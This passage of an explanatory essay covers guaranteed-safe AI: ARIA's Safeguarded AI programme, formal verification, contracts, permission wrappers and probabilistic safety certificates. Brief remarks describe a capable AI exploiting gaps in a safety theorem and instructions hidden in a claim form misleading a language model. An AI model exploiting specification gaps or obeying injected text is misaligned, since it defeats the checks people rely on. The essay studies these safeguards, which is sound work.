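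A policy can do harm before its time limit expires, for example by draining the wetland. Training can also produce a network that pursues something other than its reward. davidad answers that model-checking would rule out harmful behaviour whatever its cause, as long as the specification forbids it. The time limit therefore protects people reliably only if the other three hypotheses also hold.

### Would a false hypothesis show in time?

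davidad claimed that if any of the four hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment, so that the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". For model-checking this is convincing. If nobody can produce the proof, the policy doesn't go into use, and the authority has lost only money and time.

A false scientific hypothesis could be harder to notice. Suppose the world model leaves out a weakness in the dam's foundations. The proof then succeeds, and the policy looks as safe as if the foundations were sound. The AI service that looks for surprising futures may not help, because it finds futures that the model wrongly allows, not ones that it wrongly rules out. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that credal sets don't solve the problem of facts nobody has thought of. Engineers might still notice the omission by comparing the model with past dam failures.

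Missing requirements are easier to find, since people can often recognise a terrible outcome. But the elicitors have to produce that outcome first, and they can only search futures that the world model describes. The commenter who raised the problem of range also warned that an AI capable of finding a good policy would tend to exploit any gap in the theorem. Whether davidad's claim holds therefore depends largely on how well people can review the model, which his proof can't establish.

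### From a blog post to a £59 million programme

davidad got the chance to test some of these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds high-risk research. He became director of a programme called Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million behind it. When ARIA unveiled its plans in April 2024, it compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

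The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), narrowed the world model to what matters for one application. A "gatekeeper" would use that model to keep an AI system within agreed limits. If the live check failed, control would pass to a backup policy with stronger guarantees but poorer performance. At the reservoir, the backup might be a cautious fixed schedule.

davidad divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was to answer one common doubt:

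| Area | The doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | Provably safe AI would be too expensive to compete | A trained controller for a complex simulated system that outperforms uncertified ones and has proven safety limits |
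| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that runs such a system in practice |

The thesis also had a political purpose. davidad wanted to convince researchers that this route could make powerful AI safe in under 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In his game-theoretic model, rival powers would find it rational to follow the route together if it met those thresholds. He described the model as simplified, and the thresholds depend on his assumptions about what those powers want.

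ARIA began with theory and small application projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £5.4 million for about ten application teams in 2024. The largest single award was to be £18 million for one non-profit organisation to carry out all the machine-learning research. ARIA set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for applications.

ARIA never made the £18 million award. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, davidad said the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the abilities the award was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway, and thought he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. When he told colleagues this, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the money to the tools.

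ARIA then cancelled a planned second phase on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls equipment such as a power grid, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original applications were meant to show a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general chat interface. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, and it concluded that events had proved this assumption wrong.

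Cybersecurity also offers quicker feedback. davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections that power grids and water systems now run over the internet. In tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, verified components such as the seL4 kernel had already withstood sustained expert attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A river authority that operates its gates remotely could use such a firewall even if nobody ever verified its policy for releasing water.

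davidad then became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), she wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. It is due to end in late 2027.

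The tools keep much of the 2022 design. Ammann wants a common language for models of very different systems, storage that lets many AI agents edit and check proofs at once, and interfaces through which people can state goals and inspect assumptions. Research on how stakeholders might deliberate and bargain over acceptable risks also continues. She compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. She writes that it remains an open question how much help the programme can get from AI agents that may not be reliable or aligned.

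### What the applied work has delivered

The applied result ARIA describes in most detail comes from a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses. The team is working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA doesn't report a certified controller in operation or a measured improvement in deliveries.

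The first phase had modest aims, so this is less disappointing than it sounds. In his 2024 thesis, davidad asked those teams to find out what users needed and to draft models by hand before the programme's own tools existed. ARIA cancelled the stage that might have produced working systems, although it said it might extend a few of the strongest projects.

The theory is further along. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven as closed, including Kosoy's, and others as still active. As of November 2026, the new cybersecurity work had no results to judge. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its first call and was accepting further proposals. New teams will build software with machine-checked proofs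 in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

### What the pivot says about the original idea

The pivot is little evidence about whether the technical hypotheses are true, because ARIA cancelled the stages that would have tested them most directly. Nobody tried to certify a controller for a power grid and failed, for example. Faster AI progress could make the original plan easier, since the plan relies on capable AI to write models and search for proofs.

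It does count against the plan's assumptions about timing and politics. Kolly and Segerie warned in 2023 that major developers would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and that the plan could fail if very capable AI arrived before they agreed. davidad's model-checking hypothesis also requires the method to be ready while a strong enough coalition still wants it. Ammann's judgement that agreement has become less likely weakens that part of the hypothesis, even if the mathematics eventually works. A river authority needs such an agreement less, because it could require a verified policy for its own dam without any foreign government's consent.

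The shortage of small demonstrations is a more direct reason for technical doubt. The 2023 roadmap included a toy version of the video game *Super Mario* that would use infra-Bayesian methods. In a later review, one of the essay's two authors wrote that if this was simple to build, it should have existed by then. He called the complete lack of prototypes his main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. Another commenter, who had studied the mathematics under Kosoy for half a year, couldn't work out what the phrase meant. According to a later comment, an ARIA funding call did propose testing the gatekeeper in a video game.

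### Starting small, or without a centre

davidad had also considered a more modest beginning. With him and Segerie, Turan, Collins and colleagues proposed in May 2023 to try a simplified version on ordinary institutional decisions, such as dividing a budget. The possible choices are then easy to write down. If *f*(*i*) is the amount that proposal *i* receives and *b* is the whole budget, a choice is allowed when

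*f*(*i*) ≥ 0 for every proposal *i*, and the sum of all *f*(*i*) ≤ *b*

At first, the world model could be a council of experts who write down the outcomes they expect from each choice. Stakeholders would name the features they care about, such as fairness, and set their relative importance with sliders. A program would then calculate a bargain. Experts' written opinions can't support a proof that the dam is safe, but this trial would show whether a board can use the process.

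A group of researchers and entrepreneurs proposed the Gaia Network in December 2023. Its designers compare it to the web, but people and organisations would publish models instead of pages. Each model would cover one thing, such as a farm or a stretch of river, and the models would exchange predictions with each other without a central model. A farmers' union and a water company could publish rival models of the same groundwater, and users would choose whichever predicted better. A shared measure of how much a model had improved users' knowledge would help them set a price for it.

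davidad's architecture places modelling and action far apart, with planning, bargaining and a vote in between. A Gaia agent would observe its own piece of the world, update its model and recommend or take the next action, so that reality tested the model continually. The designers expect that businesses and scientists would contribute for ordinary commercial reasons, and doubt that a collaboration like CERN, the European physics laboratory, could grow a thousandfold. They would start with ordinary probabilities and switch to credal sets once the software exists.

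The network's designers argue that it can be trusted because new observations gradually correct bad models. The network also never deletes anything, so users can go back and give less weight to a source that has misled them. The designers call this a heuristic argument. It is strongest where feedback is frequent. A model of daily river levels can be tested every day, but a model of the worst flood in a century may go untested for decades, and in the meantime a rival model that ignores such floods can score just as well. The designers also leave open how to prevent collusion between agents.

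Fangorn, a prototype from the first half of 2023, assessed the health of land in farming and conservation projects. A community-based organisation in Colombia was a main partner. GPT-4 helped turn field reports and expert knowledge into a model, which then combined the projects' own data with satellite observations. The prototype lacked some crucial elements of the full design, and the team couldn't afford to make it ready for general use.

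A network like this could give the river authority useful models of rainfall and groundwater long before anyone finished a verified model of the whole valley, but it wouldn't provide a certificate for the dam. When the union's model and the water company's model gave different predictions of who would run out of water in August, the board would still have to decide which one to act on.

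## Which parts of a decision can a machine check?

Ordinary programs suit jobs whose rules people can write down in full. Such rules can cover much more of some of the river authority's tasks than of others.

| Task | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the gate-control code | Whether the code meets its specification | Whether the specification is the right one |
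| Costing a defence scheme | The arithmetic, and whether the total stays within budget | Whether the estimates are realistic |
| Granting access | Whether whoever requests an action has permission to take it | Whether the action is wise |
| Applying legal rules | Whether the stated facts meet rules about dates, amounts and categories | Whether the facts are true, and what words like "reasonable" mean |
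| Forecasting floods | Accuracy, but only after the event | How far to trust the forecast today |
| Choosing between town and farms | Whether a plan applies the priorities that the board has set | What the priorities should be |

A program can check a model's high-water forecasts by comparing the stated chances with how often high water followed. This takes several hundred forecasts, because a single day's outcome can't show that a forecast of a 30% chance was wrong. Daily forecasts build up that record within a few years, but forecasts of rare floods may take decades.

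The board has to decide how many flooded barns are as bad as one flooded house, because no calculation can determine that. Once the board has chosen a figure, a program can check that a plan applies it in every case.

### Finding and checking

Suppose the authority has 45 possible small schemes, such as culverts and pumping stations, each protecting different homes. It wants a set of them that costs at most £40 million and protects at least 2,000 homes. There are about 35 trillion possible sets (2⁴⁵), and a program that tried a million a second would need more than a year to try them all. But a program can easily check a proposed set by adding up the schemes' costs and the number of homes they protect.

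A good search method skips most of the sets, and an AI model can guide it without the authority having to trust the model.

Confirming that no cheaper set would do takes more work, because the authority needs a proof that rules out every cheaper set. Such a proof can be very long, but a machine can still check it.

Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking such proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or an AI model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. (It is unrelated to operating-system kernels such as seL4.) *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, while the tools and library used to construct proofs contain millions. A bug in those tools may produce a broken proof, but the kernel should reject it.

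Machine-checked proof changes what people have to review. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chip-design project in which no human reviewed any proof. People only had to check that the kernel had accepted the proof and that the statement was the one they intended.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that if the function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. This statement takes one line in Lean, and the proof takes 17 million lines.

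People had written that one line before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it sixteen months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Alpöge therefore had to prove a statement that others had already settled and vetted.

The day after the release, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against four criteria: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. *ProofVMM* (2026) credits criteria of this kind to an analysis by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

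To test whether the code proved the right statement, volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code. To test the proof, they ran several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. The checkers read an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Two of the checkers have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

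*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. One checker accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another took about 28 minutes. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof. A river authority would also need a rule for when a checker gives no verdict, such as keeping to the last approved schedule.

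Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to establish that the hypothesis is true, although mathematicians will want to understand the ideas in them. But somebody had to understand the one-line statement and the definitions behind it. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel checks proofs, not statements, so a valid proof can establish something other than what its author meant. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) adds that people must examine the informal account of a result and any claims about its originality.

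The river authority's statements would be newer than the Riemann hypothesis and less widely examined. Suppose its specification limits the average release over a day. A schedule that releases the whole day's water in one hour meets that limit, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

### Verified software under attack

Engineers were proving properties of working software long before AI could help. In 2009, a team in Sydney completed a proof that the seL4 microkernel, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse.

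DARPA tested the practical value of such proofs in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small drone and then of a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and professional attackers tried to break in. On the helicopter, the attackers started with control of the compartment of the onboard computer that handled a camera. They could crash that compartment but could not get out of it or disturb the flight.

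The engineers had not verified the camera's software, which was presumably full of bugs, but seL4 kept it apart from the flight controls. A river authority could likewise let an unverified AI model read weather reports on the computer that runs the gates, as long as a verified kernel keeps the model apart from the gate controls. The attacks tested whether outsiders could take over the helicopter, so they could not have shown whether its flight plan was good.

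AI is now reducing the effort this kind of work takes. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) uses language models to direct a bounded model checker, a program that examines every possible run of some code up to a fixed length. The models choose what to check and suggest what each function should guarantee, and the checker establishes the results. The system found confirmed defects in heavily tested code, including real device drivers. When the checker finds no defects, that result covers only runs up to the fixed length.

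### Joining guarantees with contracts

Verifying a whole system at once is usually too hard, so engineers give each component a contract. The contract states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Suppose two programs operate the gates:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Its record of the previous order is correct | Each hourly order differs from the previous one by at most 20 m³ per second |
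| Gate controller | Each order differs from the previous one by at most 25 m³ per second | It completes every order within ten minutes |

A change of at most 20 is also a change of at most 25, so the scheduler's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption. The authority can therefore join the two contracts without anyone having to analyse the two programs together. If the scheduler's record is correct, the controller completes every order within ten minutes. If a supplier replaces the scheduler, the authority only has to check that the new one keeps its changes within 25.

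The combined guarantee fails if an assumption is false. During a storm, an engineer might bypass the scheduler and order an increase of 80. Both proofs remain valid, but the controller's guarantee no longer applies, and the gates may still be moving when the next order arrives.

Circular assumptions are harder to spot. Suppose the supplier updates the scheduler to add any shortfall from the previous hour to the next order. The scheduler's changes are now guaranteed to be small only if the controller completed the previous order, and the controller is guaranteed to complete an order only if the change is small. Both contracts can be true even when the changes are large and the controller misses orders. If a power cut leaves one order 60 short, the next may change by 80. The controller may then miss that order too, and the shortfall carries over again.

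A designer can still use such a loop by reasoning forward in time. If the gates start in the right position, the first order is small enough, so the controller completes it. That makes the second order small enough, and so on. The argument depends on a correct start, which the system no longer has after the power cut.

Researchers are now writing contracts for AI agents. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent guarantees that it will pay refunds only within its authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about that limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the effects of a change through the links between contracts. If a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can follow the links to every guarantee whose proof depended on the old policy.

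*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) applies the same rule to office procedures. In this design, staff or AI models draw a procedure as a diagram, with conditions that must hold before and after each step. A procedure may enter the shared library only if a proof assistant confirms that the conditions after each step imply those required before the next. The diagram also marks which steps depend on people, AI models or outside systems, and the proof treats the results of those steps as assumptions.

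The proof-checking part was still in development when the paper appeared. An earlier prototype without it ran at three clinics during 2025 and completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs. That figure covers only one step, placing an order in the patient-record system. It shows that clinics can work from such diagrams, but it isn't evidence about verification. At the clinic that used the prototype all year, 98.96% of runs succeeded, but only 88.90% did at a clinic within a larger organisation with more complicated permissions. Morris and colleagues attribute none of the failures to the diagrams. Their verified procedures can't contain loops, so the proof wouldn't cover an instruction to revise a flood plan until it passes.

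### Checking permissions

Permissions suit mechanical checking because the rules are short and the answer is yes or no. Amazon Web Services used Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for access rules, according to the Lean website. Amazon's engineers then gave the verified model and the working code the same inputs and compared the outputs.

*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks every request an AI workflow makes to do something outside its own calculations, including using memory, consulting a model and calling another program. The wrapper checks each request for trust and permission before passing it on. McCann's formal development contains 454 theorems, all checked by a proof assistant. One establishes that no program written for the system can act without going through the wrapper, and another that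 the wrapper doesn't change the results of actions it allows. The flood project's purchasing agent could therefore plan freely but could not sign a contract unless the wrapper allowed it.

The wrapper checks the kind of action and the requester's rights, not whether a purchase is a good one. When a check fails, the program in McCann's model stalls forever. That prevents unauthorised actions, but it would be a poor response if a controller were halfway through opening a gate in a flood. The theorems also describe an abstract model, not the software an organisation would install. To connect the two, McCann relies on a test with more than 70,000 random request sequences, which found no disagreement.

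### Translating text into logic

Many legal rules suit an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. But statutes, letters and case files are in ordinary language, so they must first be translated into such conditions. Several recent systems use a language model to do this. If the model makes a mistake in the translation, the solver's result may be wrong even though its logic is correct.

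Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested explanations of decisions about CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 model translated the regulations and the agency's explanation in each case into logic. A solver then looked for a contradiction and listed the regulations involved in any it found. A contradiction means that the explanation doesn't justify the decision, although the decision may still be right.

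The researchers took 50 cases from appeal records and made a faulty copy of each by reversing the outcome, so that a letter about excessive income supposedly justified an approval. The system classified 97.7% of the examples correctly. It was worse at naming the regulation at fault, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. These scores penalize both missed and wrongly named regulations, and a perfect result is 1. Real errors are rarely as blatant as a reversed outcome, and the researchers chose cases that depend on a single regulation. They also acknowledge that logical rules can't fully capture discretion or deliberately open legal standards.

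One of their examples shows how a translation can leave something out. The hearing record lists two monthly income limits for a one-person household, $1,354 in general and $2,082 for people in a special eligibility category. The translated case contains only the higher limit. The omission made no difference to the claimant, whose income of $2,678 exceeded both limits, but for someone earning $1,700 the result would have depended on which limit applied.

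*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials. A language model turns the trial's entry requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions and marks each fact as observed, filled in under a stated policy, or unknown. A solver then decides whether the patient qualifies, lists the assumptions behind the answer, and finds the smallest change that would reverse it.

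On 363 patient–trial pairs from a public benchmark, VERDICT scored an F1 of 0.828 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.776 for the best method that used the same model without a solver. The researchers traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark:

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information that VERDICT filled in differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| A benchmark label that measured relevance more than strict eligibility | 14 |
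| A mistake in translating text into logic | 10 |
| A requirement that nobody could check from the patient's record | 3 |
| A trial description with a section missing | 1 |

Translation mistakes therefore changed 2.8% of all decisions (10 of 363). The researchers traced only the disagreements, so they would not have counted mistakes that left the answer right. The larger source of disagreement was the policy question of what to assume when a record lacks information. A river authority that compensates farmers would face the same question whenever a claim form omitted the date of the last flood.

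The solver's advantage was clearer in consistency. Language models working without a solver reached the decision required by the policy for missing information in only 71% to 81% of cases, even when the researchers had already applied that policy to each condition. The reasons these models gave also did not always determine their decisions. When the researchers changed a patient's record to remove the stated grounds for rejection, the models reversed their decision at most 65% of the time, although a clinician judged only about 80% of the altered records valid. VERDICT's decision always changes when its stated grounds do, if the translation is correct. The patient records were synthetic, and a single clinician rated the explanations.

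Faulty translation reduced accuracy much more in a study of insurance claims. In *ATA*, Peer and Stabinger (2025) had a language model turn insurance contracts of 20 to 50 pages into logical rules. On travel claims, the system was right 72.94% of the time. The researchers then corrected the rules by comparing them with the contract, without looking at the test claims, and accuracy rose to 87.17%. Missing clauses, missing concepts and ambiguous definitions each accounted for nearly five percentage points of the gain. Peer and Stabinger work for a company that develops such systems, made the corrections themselves and could not publish the data.

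The 2.8% and 14 percentage point figures measure different kinds of error, but together they suggest where people should spend their time. A mistake in a translated rule can affect every case the rule covers, but people can correct it once. The facts of each case need a new translation, so the authority would have to check samples of them or let applicants see and correct what the system recorded.

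The separation also limits what a malicious applicant can do. Instructions hidden in a farmer's claim could not rewrite the rule on compensation, because the solver doesn't follow instructions in the text. They might still cause the language model to record a larger flooded field. Peer and Stabinger describe their system as immune to such attacks but acknowledge this weakness.

### Models that prove their own answers

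A model's test score indicates how often it is right, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove each answer to a verifier. After the model gives an answer, the verifier sends the model one or more questions, then accepts or rejects the answer.

An honest prover must always be able to convince the verifier of a correct answer. For any wrong answer, the chance of acceptance must be at most a small number *s*, however powerful the prover is. If a model convinces the verifier on a share *β* of questions, at least a share *β* − *s* of its answers are correct. With *β* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.001, that is 94.9%. The limit *s* also protects each user, because a wrong answer to any particular question has at most a 0.1% chance of being accepted. The authority could pass the rejected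 answers to its engineers.

For example, a model answers that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6, and supplies the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84 as proof. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

A model can learn to prove its answers to a verifier by imitating successful exchanges, or by trial and error, with a reward each time the verifier accepts a proof. Amit and colleagues say developers now widely use a version of the second method to train language models. In their own, much smaller experiment, the best model proved 96% of its answers about greatest common divisors, according to an online summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

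The method works only where somebody can write a sound verifier. In theory, that is possible for a very large class of mathematical problems, and designers can sometimes split a task so that some of its pieces belong to that class.

### Does the certificate belong to the running program?

A proof about one version of the gate controller gives no protection if the dam runs another. The usual remedy is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Sutherland published fingerprints for the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis and for each of its 175,187 compiled files, so others could confirm they were checking the same proof. The authority could put the controller's fingerprint in its certificate and set the computer to block any program whose fingerprint doesn't match.

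The engineers who run the dam can make that comparison themselves, but an outside regulator needs evidence that the computer made it. With a technique called attestation, a protected chip measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the software can't read. The regulator then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

McCann uses certificates to justify an assumption in his theorems, that the modules in a workflow can only request actions and never carry them out directly. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) explains why relying on developers to follow such rules is fragile. According to *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), the system instead compiles each module into a restricted format and attaches a cryptographic certificate that it meets the rule.

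Even when the fingerprints match, the proof may cover only part of the path from specification to machine. In the chip project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Lean checked the step from the specification to the first design files. Separate software had to check that later versions of the design were equivalent, because nobody had published a general tool for importing that design language into Lean. The authority would face similar gaps between the program it verified and the processor that moves the gates. It would also need a new certificate after every software update, since the updated file has a different fingerprint.

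## What does a safety proof say about the real world?

A certificate for the gate controller can show that the program meets its specification, but whether the town stays dry also depends on rain, soil and people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed a framework for extending proofs from programs to their effects on the world. davidad was one of its two lead authors, and its other authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Like davidad's earlier plan, the framework combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. It is broader because it leaves open how developers build each part and the AI whose output the verifier checks.

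The paper argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. Testers may miss the failure that matters, conditions may change after the test, and rare events take too long to test. The river authority would need about 300 flood-free years, in an unchanging climate, before its records alone could show with 95% confidence that the town's flood risk was below 1% a year. Even if the risk were exactly 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of no flood in that time. Bridge builders once learned mainly from collapses. According to the paper, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s fell within the decade, and deeper engineering theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

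### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest grade | What the river authority might aim for | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
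| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to express formally | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee in numbers | 9: an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be valid within the world model | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The paper requires a verifier of at least grade 8 for a strong guarantee. A grade 6 verifier samples possible cases and would cover all of them if it ran forever, but when it stops, nobody knows how much it has missed. A grade 8 verifier can also calculate how much remains unchecked.

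An authority can mix grades. For example, it might have a very exact model of its gates and a rough one of how residents respond to a flood warning. For human behaviour, the paper suggests listing the possible responses without assigning probabilities, then requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. High grades in one part don't make up for low grades in another, though, so a flawless proof about an unexamined simulator is only as informative as the simulator.

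### The guarantee as a bound

For every probability distribution *P* in the credal set *C*, the guarantee is

*P*(harm, if the authority follows policy *π*) ≤ *ε*

Here *π* (pi) is the policy for releasing water, and harm means water entering the town at least once in a year. Each *P* is one complete account of how likely the river's possible behaviours are. The set *C* contains every account the authority isn't prepared to rule out. The limit *ε* (epsilon) is the highest risk the authority will accept. Somebody has to choose this limit, so suppose they choose 1%.

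The authority's hydrologists have three models and can't agree on how likely each is to be right. They calculate the flood risk under two release policies:

| Model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Storms stay as they are in the records | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Storms grow heavier as the climate warms | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Storms fall on soil that is already saturated | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Average of the three | 0.97% | 0.73% |
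| Highest of the three | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Policy A passes on average, but the average treats the three models as equally likely, and nobody has justified that. If the authority gave the saturated-soil model half the weight and split the rest equally between the other two, A's risk would be 1.125%. The guarantee needs no weights because a policy must pass under every model. Policy A therefore fails, with a risk of 1.6% on saturated soil, and policy B passes, with a highest risk of 0.9%.

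If storms stay as they are in the records, this caution leaves the town with more frequent floods under policy B than it would have had under policy A.

The credal set also contains every mixture of the three models, and there are infinitely many of these. The verifier doesn't have to check them separately. If the models have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1, the risk of policy B is

*w*₁ × 0.6% + *w*₂ × 0.7% + *w*₃ × 0.9%

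This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest of the three numbers. A policy that passes under all three original models, which are the extreme points of the set, therefore passes under every mixture of them.

A mixture here means that one model is right all year, but the authority doesn't know which. A river could instead follow the warming model in autumn and the saturated-soil model in winter. Its yearly risk could then be higher than either model gives, if each model's dangerous storms come in a different season. An authority that considers such switching possible has to include it in *C*.

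If the true distribution lies outside *C*, the guarantee gives no information about the real risk. For example, if none of the models allows for a landslide that sends a wave into the reservoir, the true risk under policy B might be 3% even though the proof is valid. The authority can make such an omission less likely by adding models, but each addition can raise the highest risk and never lower it. A fourth model that gave policy B a risk of 1.2% would leave the authority with no certified policy.

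### How a certificate establishes the bound

A program can calculate the risks in the table directly for a simple model, but a realistic model has too many possible futures to follow. A supermartingale certificate can establish a limit on the risk without following them. It is a score, calculated from the current state, that never falls below zero and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next.

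A gambling example shows why this helps. Someone who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at £100 would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in such games. This result is called Ville's inequality.

Now suppose that a storm has left the reservoir five steps below the top. Each day the water rises by one step with a probability of 25% or falls by one step with a probability of 75%. The danger ends when the water is back at its normal level, ten steps below the top. Let the score be 1 at the top, ⅓ one step down, ⅑ two steps down, and so on. A rise triples the score and a fall divides it by three, so tomorrow's average score is today's multiplied by

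0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 1

The score doesn't rise on average. It starts at 1/243 and would have to reach 1 for the reservoir to overflow, so the probability of an overflow is at most 1/243, or about 0.4%. If the water started four steps below the top, the limit would be 1/81, or about 1.2%, and the policy would fail the 1% test.

The verifier only has to check what happens in a single day at each level. The same score also covers a credal set in which the chance of a rise is anything up to 25%, since the average score still doesn't increase, even when that chance changes from day to day. Such a certificate can therefore handle the switching that simple mixtures leave out.

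Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, extend these certificates to models with unknown values. They treat an unknown value, such as the chance of a rise, as a part of the state that never changes, so one certificate can cover the whole range of values. They automate the method for systems with continuous quantities and test a prototype on random walks, which resemble the reservoir example. In one version of their guarantee, the policy may depend on the unknown value. An authority that can't measure the value couldn't follow such a policy, so it would have to fix its policy first and then look for a certificate.

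Finding a suitable score is much harder than checking one. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses neural networks as certificates for systems that change continuously under random disturbances. Its method handles larger systems than earlier methods could, but it reaches its practical limits at around five dimensions. A reservoir model that tracks storage, inflow, soil moisture, snow and the downstream river level already has five dimensions.

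Building the world model is a separate difficulty. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn a world model whose error can be measured, and argues for combining learning with verification from the start. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority but describes world models with formal guarantees as still hard to build.

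### Noticing that the model is wrong

Suppose the chance of a daily rise is really 30%. The score then grows by about 13% a day on average, and the probability of an overflow is about 1.4%. The authority could not discover this from the original proof, but it might by observing the river.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for this kind of evidence. The monitor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets at each step that the score will rise by more than the certificate allows. As long as the certificate holds, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so Ville's inequality also limits the monitor's chance of large winnings. If it raises an alarm on reaching £20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs.

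That limit applies to false alarms but not to changes the monitor misses. Giacobbe and colleagues showed in experiments that the monitor can detect changed conditions, but it needs time to build up evidence, and a wet week could flood the town before it raises an alarm.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend pairing a monitor with a trustworthy backup, because some systems are too dangerous to switch off. They also suggest certifying a policy for a limited period. Suppose the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of going wrong each day, and the policy is certain to be safe while the model holds. The probability that the policy stays safe for 30 days is then at least 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. Over a year, that lower bound drops to about 69%, so the authority could not claim a yearly flood risk below 1%.

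### Can anyone model the world well enough?

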